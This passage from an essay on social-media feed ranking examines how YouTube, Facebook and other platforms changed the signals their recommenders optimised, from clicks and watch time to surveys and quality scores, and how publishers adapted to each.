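So the objection stands for political content, though it may be possible to reduce the problem. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Many tweets also tied, because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of at random, the new feed had much less of that hostility and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side.

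Platforms can also point out that people keep coming back, when one might expect them to leave if the feed were bad for them. Besides Twitter's internal results on time spent, platforms can cite an independent experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. According to notes on the paper, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers switched people to the algorithmic feed.

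In the two-self model, this argument is partly right. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how long the impulsive self will stay, so people who return must be getting some benefit. But a user whose feed has a moreishness of 0.8 returns for a benefit of 1, when a feed with no moreishness would have given 5. If users judge their own weakness correctly, retention can rule out a feed that leaves them worse off than staying away, but it can't show that the feed is the one they would choose. Platforms may not have to give up retention to listen to their users. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in the ranking can improve retention.

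## What happened when feeds changed the signal they optimised

Early recommender systems asked people for their opinions. Netflix's first ones relied on star ratings, according to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, but few people would rate everything they watched. Designers turned to clicks, which users produce without extra effort, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing articles based on people's click histories. YouTube and Facebook have since changed the main signals behind their recommendations, with mixed results.

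### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

In early 2011 YouTube's engineers were training its recommender to maximise views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* tells the story through Cristos Goodrow, then an engineering director there. Views surged, but often because people kept clicking without finding what they wanted. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then try one clip after another. The system counted every click as a success.

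Suppose a viewer watches four misleading clips for ten seconds each, then finds real footage and watches it for 20 minutes. The misleading clips get 80 per cent of the credit if the label is clicks, but about 3 per cent (40 seconds out of 1,240) if it is watch time. YouTube switched its suggested videos to watch time in March 2012 and later announced the same change for search.

Views fell by about 20 per cent in a day, but just as many people kept visiting, and they watched for longer. Goodrow took calls from creators who had lost income, including one who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. The change also suited YouTube, because people who watch for longer see more advertisements.

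Creators began adapting within months. In a 2012 post, YouTube said that some were shortening their videos so that viewers would finish more of each one, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. It warned both groups that this might backfire, because the system favoured videos that led to longer viewing sessions. But padding can still increase watch time. If viewers watch an average of 70 per cent of a 6-minute video, they watch 4.2 minutes. If they watch only 40 per cent of a padded 14-minute version, they watch 5.6 minutes, and the session also gets longer unless they make up for the extra 1.4 minutes by watching less afterwards.

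The comedian Cody Ko told Digiday that YouTube's algorithm favoured longer videos, and Ko's own grew from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. The algorithm was not the only reason, because longer videos also have room for more advertisements and YouTube had removed advertisements from some of Ko's videos. A study described by Tubefilter (2018) followed YouTube's recommendations through chains of five videos. The average length rose from 9 minutes 31 seconds at the start to 14 minutes 50 seconds at the end. Average views also rose, from 8 million to over 40 million, so the system may have favoured popular videos that happened to be long.

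Watch time also became a company target. Susan Wojcicki, who took over YouTube in 2014, embraced a goal of a billion hours a day. Bloomberg reported that executives were so preoccupied with raising watch time that they did not act on employees' warnings about extreme and misleading videos. Goodhart had noticed the same reluctance in authorities that want to show they have met a target.

### YouTube goes back to asking

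YouTube said in a 2021 article that time spent watching videos can be wasted, as when someone stays up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. It had therefore begun asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never see or answer a survey, so a model predicts how they would have answered. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

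YouTube added surveys to its older signals without clearly replacing them. When Fortune (2019) reported on YouTube's new quality metrics, the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. YouTube's 2021 article still listed clicks and watch time among its signals.

Predicted answers are also a much weaker signal than real ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop of platform staff and academics that Milli and colleagues cite. One platform there said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, picking the video with the highest predicted answer out of 100 would raise the actual answer by about 0.5 standard deviations, which is useful but only a fifth of the 2.51 that perfect predictions would deliver.

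Viewers can also be satisfied with something false. YouTube points out that some people report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore pays people to assess how trustworthy videos and channels are, and trains a model to imitate their assessments, which are judgment labels. After YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The demotion clearly reduced viewing, but the figure doesn't measure whether viewers ended up better informed.

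### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In 2018 Facebook began to optimise its feed for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a metric that gave more weight to comments, shares and similar activity, particularly between people who know each other. The company said posts from businesses and the media had been crowding out posts from friends and family, and that people got more from talking to each other than from passive scrolling.

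Facebook kept some users on the old ranking for comparison, and leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues give the results. In a 2018 test, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. According to a 2019 document, MSI had little or no measurable effect on whether people said their feed showed them the people who were important to them, although the stated purpose of the change was close to that.

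Part of the difficulty with ranking posts by comments is that a comment can be an insult. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. The posts with the widest reach got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. In 2021 the company stopped using the likelihood of comments or shares as a reason to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used different ranking rules for political and health posts.

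There is less evidence about how publishers responded to MSI in particular. In the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, says many publishers told the company that its incentives were leading them to publish things they weren't proud of. He does not say when they complained or connect the complaints to the 2018 change.

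Other publishers copied popular posts. In 2019 a Facebook analyst, Jeff Allen, found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost things that had already done well. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains why this might work. The best predictors of whether someone will engage with a post often include how other people have responded to it and how that person has responded to similar posts. Someone who copies a proven success therefore doesn't need to be good at writing posts. But copying would also have worked under Facebook's earlier engagement ranking, so we can learn little about MSI from it.

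### A campaign that taught the recommender

The behaviour of people other than publishers also affects what a feed promotes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. In April and May 2022, the app had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended once a user had received one reminder, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user receives in a day.

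During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the boost than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Only 18.5 per cent of the group with the boost had received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. If the whole effect came from the additional reminders, one reminder clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people who received it only because of the boost. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher, but the effect on total use had disappeared.

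Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender, in roughly these steps:

1. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, and rarely showed them celebrity videos.
2. Because those users rarely saw such videos, their behaviour gave the system little reason to change its estimate.
3. The boost put a celebrity in front of them, and they watched.
4. The system learned from this and kept recommending related videos after the boost had ended.

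Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was about 3.9 per cent higher in the boosted group's feeds than in the control group's, and the share of car videos was 1.8 per cent lower. The categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the campaign. The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on live streams, which a different system recommends.

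The rise in late-night use is well established because the app assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain because Luo and colleagues inferred the retraining from changes in the feed and could not observe it directly. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent over those eight weeks, which is surprisingly little if the system had detected unmet demand for them. The researchers report that the effect was largest among users who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos, but their table shows no statistically significant differences between the groups. They acknowledge that the clips may have worked partly as advertising for the app.

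If they are right, the campaign's failure trained the recommender in the wrong direction. The campaign was meant to get people to go to bed, but the recommender was learning from watch time and similar signals, which counted the result as a success. Any temporary experiment on a live feed could have the same side effect, because the system can learn from the behaviour the experiment produces.

### Quality scores

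Cunningham and colleagues define a quality score as a rating of a post that doesn't depend on who is looking at it, such as the chance that it is clickbait. Platforms add these scores to predicted engagement. Facebook tested the scores' value by giving a random group of users a feed that used fewer of them. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

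YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted trashy or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a new feature after testing it for one or two weeks. Both companies would have concluded from such a short test that low-quality posts were good for business.

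Dropping engagement altogether may not improve a feed. In 2020 researchers gave some users of Facebook and Instagram a mostly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 and 20 per cent respectively. The ordinary feeds had used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, so the change removed both.

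### Survey answers

The workshop's conclusion that survey answers can improve retention rests on unpublished company findings. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention and that other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues write that they know of no clear public evidence on whether survey answers improve retention. A correlation would not show that they do, because people who like an app may both rate its posts higher and keep coming back.

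There is better evidence that ranking posts by survey answers changes what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In 2022 it ranked posts with predictions based partly on a different signal, users' clicks on the small X that removes a post from their feed. This raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and reduced what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

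It is harder to organise a campaign around a survey than around a button, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. Some users report or block posts they disagree with to hide them from other people, so platforms limit the weight of these signals. But publishers can still learn what kinds of posts the model that predicts survey answers tends to score highly.

The platform also chooses the wording of its survey questions, and people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Companies have tried different wordings until the answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees say the company chose "good for the world" because the answers were correlated with its measures of misinformation. A survey selected this way can still help a platform find bad posts, but it is poor evidence of what users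 want. Cunningham says that when platforms ask more directly, the results are mixed, and users are often fairly positive about content that the company would rather not show.

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, provides some of the missing evidence on retention. The researchers showed people a video, then asked them how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. They did the same with two older questions.

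| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Also "likely to return?" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Also "worth your time?" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Also "matches your interests?" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a clear difference. Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict how people who had not taken the survey would answer it, and used the predictions to promote some videos and demote others. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content fell by 1.36 per cent.

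The gain in visits was probably small partly because the live system had to guess the answers from behaviour and other data it already had. Two weeks is also too short to detect the kind of reversal that Facebook and YouTube saw. Bakhshi and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say their results don't establish longer-run value. Asking whether users expect to return also reflects the company's goal more than the user's, since someone who expects to be back tomorrow may also wish they could stop. "Worth your time" didn't help to predict next-day return, which is a reason to keep asking it, since it apparently measures something that return visits don't capture.

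### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

These companies all tested changes on their own platforms and chose what to publish. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested other rankings without a platform's help. They recruited people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and had them install a browser extension that could reorder, remove and add posts before they appeared. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election, and the final sample had 9,386 people.

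A control group kept the ordinary feeds. Everyone else got one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value
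- adding news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views

Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party relative to one's own, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades. Two of the alternatives had statistically significant effects on their own, adding news (0.044 standard deviations) and the version that also moved down insults and outrage (0.042).

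The effect on time spent depended on the platform.

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −22 seconds |
| Reddit | −12 seconds |
| X | +19 seconds |

Changing X's ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so the original ranking was not the best possible one for keeping them there. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed. One possible explanation is that X gave heavy weight to predicted replies at the time, which may have filled feeds with arguments that led some people to leave.

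The effects are small, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so a significant result could more easily have arisen by chance. Still, the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and changed feeds had reduced polarisation by 1 to 2 points on the same scale in two earlier experiments. The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. They also slightly worsened people's reported experience of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, with the largest declines among people who got added news or posts that defied stereotypes. A platform that ranked by satisfaction surveys might therefore have rejected one of the two alternatives that most reduced polarisation.

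Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their experiment could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and because they think politicians and journalists would write more constructively if the algorithm rewarded it. YouTube's history suggests that publishers might instead learn to satisfy the classifier. For example, a politician could open an attack with a compassionate personal story. The experiment couldn't detect this because it changed the feeds of only a few thousand people who used a browser extension, which gave nobody a reason to change what they posted.

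### Poor from the start, or worn out?

A signal that fails may have been a poor guide from the start, or it may have become one as publishers adapted to it. Replacing a signal that was always poor can bring a lasting improvement, but if it failed because publishers adapted to it, they may adapt to its replacement too.

Cunningham argues that clicks were always a poor signal of quality for anything people can't judge at once. People click on a headline before they know whether it is true. Suppose a publisher can think of ten headlines for a story, four of them true, and each headline's appeal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An honest publisher uses the most appealing true headline, which scores 80 on average. A dishonest publisher uses the most appealing of all ten, which scores 91 on average and is false six times out of ten. False headlines therefore tend to rank near the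 top from the first day.

If 10 per cent of publishers are dishonest, 6 per cent of headlines are false. If ranking by clicks then makes dishonesty so profitable that their share grows to 50 per cent, the share of false headlines rises to 30 per cent, and this increase is decay. Someone who looked at the feed only afterwards would see many false headlines at the top but couldn't tell how many had been there before.

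Even the apparent link between engagement and low quality can be misleading if researchers only examine posts that people saw. Suppose a platform has 400 posts, with 100 of each combination of engaging or dull and good or bad, so engagement and quality are unrelated. If the platform hides the posts that are both dull and bad, half of the engaging posts people see are bad, but none of the dull ones are. The filter has made engagement look like a sign of poor quality.

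Experiments that randomly assign readers to different feeds avoid this problem and can show how well a signal works with the posts that exist at the time. They can't easily show the signal's decay, because both groups get posts from the same publishers. If MSI had led publishers to write angrier posts, Facebook's comparison group would have seen many of those posts too. The Meta survey test was too short for publishers to learn much from it.

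Clicks were probably a poor signal from the start and got worse as creators gamed them, though YouTube's switch to watch time doesn't settle the question. Views dropped suddenly after the switch, and creators couldn't have replaced their videos overnight, so the drop reflected videos already on the site. But by then YouTube had been rewarding clicks for at least a year, and at least one person had left a job to make misleading videos, so gaming may already have affected those videos.

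To measure decay, researchers would need to rate newly posted material in the same way before and after a change, whether or not the feed promoted it. They would also need a comparison group of publishers who weren't ranked by the new signal, as Dranove and colleagues had when they compared states that published surgical report cards with states that did not. A platform could create this group by randomly assigning publishers instead of readers. It could rank half of them by the new signal, tell them so, and a year later have raters assess posts from both halves without knowing which half each came from. The comparison would be imperfect because the two halves would still compete for the same readers and could copy each other.

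Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on the social network Bluesky choose or create feeds of this kind. If enough people use them, publishers will have a reason to adapt their posts. Researchers could then check whether posts that the classifier rates as compassionate still seem compassionate to human readers after a year or two. Comparing users of these feeds with non-users would be less informative, because people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility are probably less hostile to begin with.
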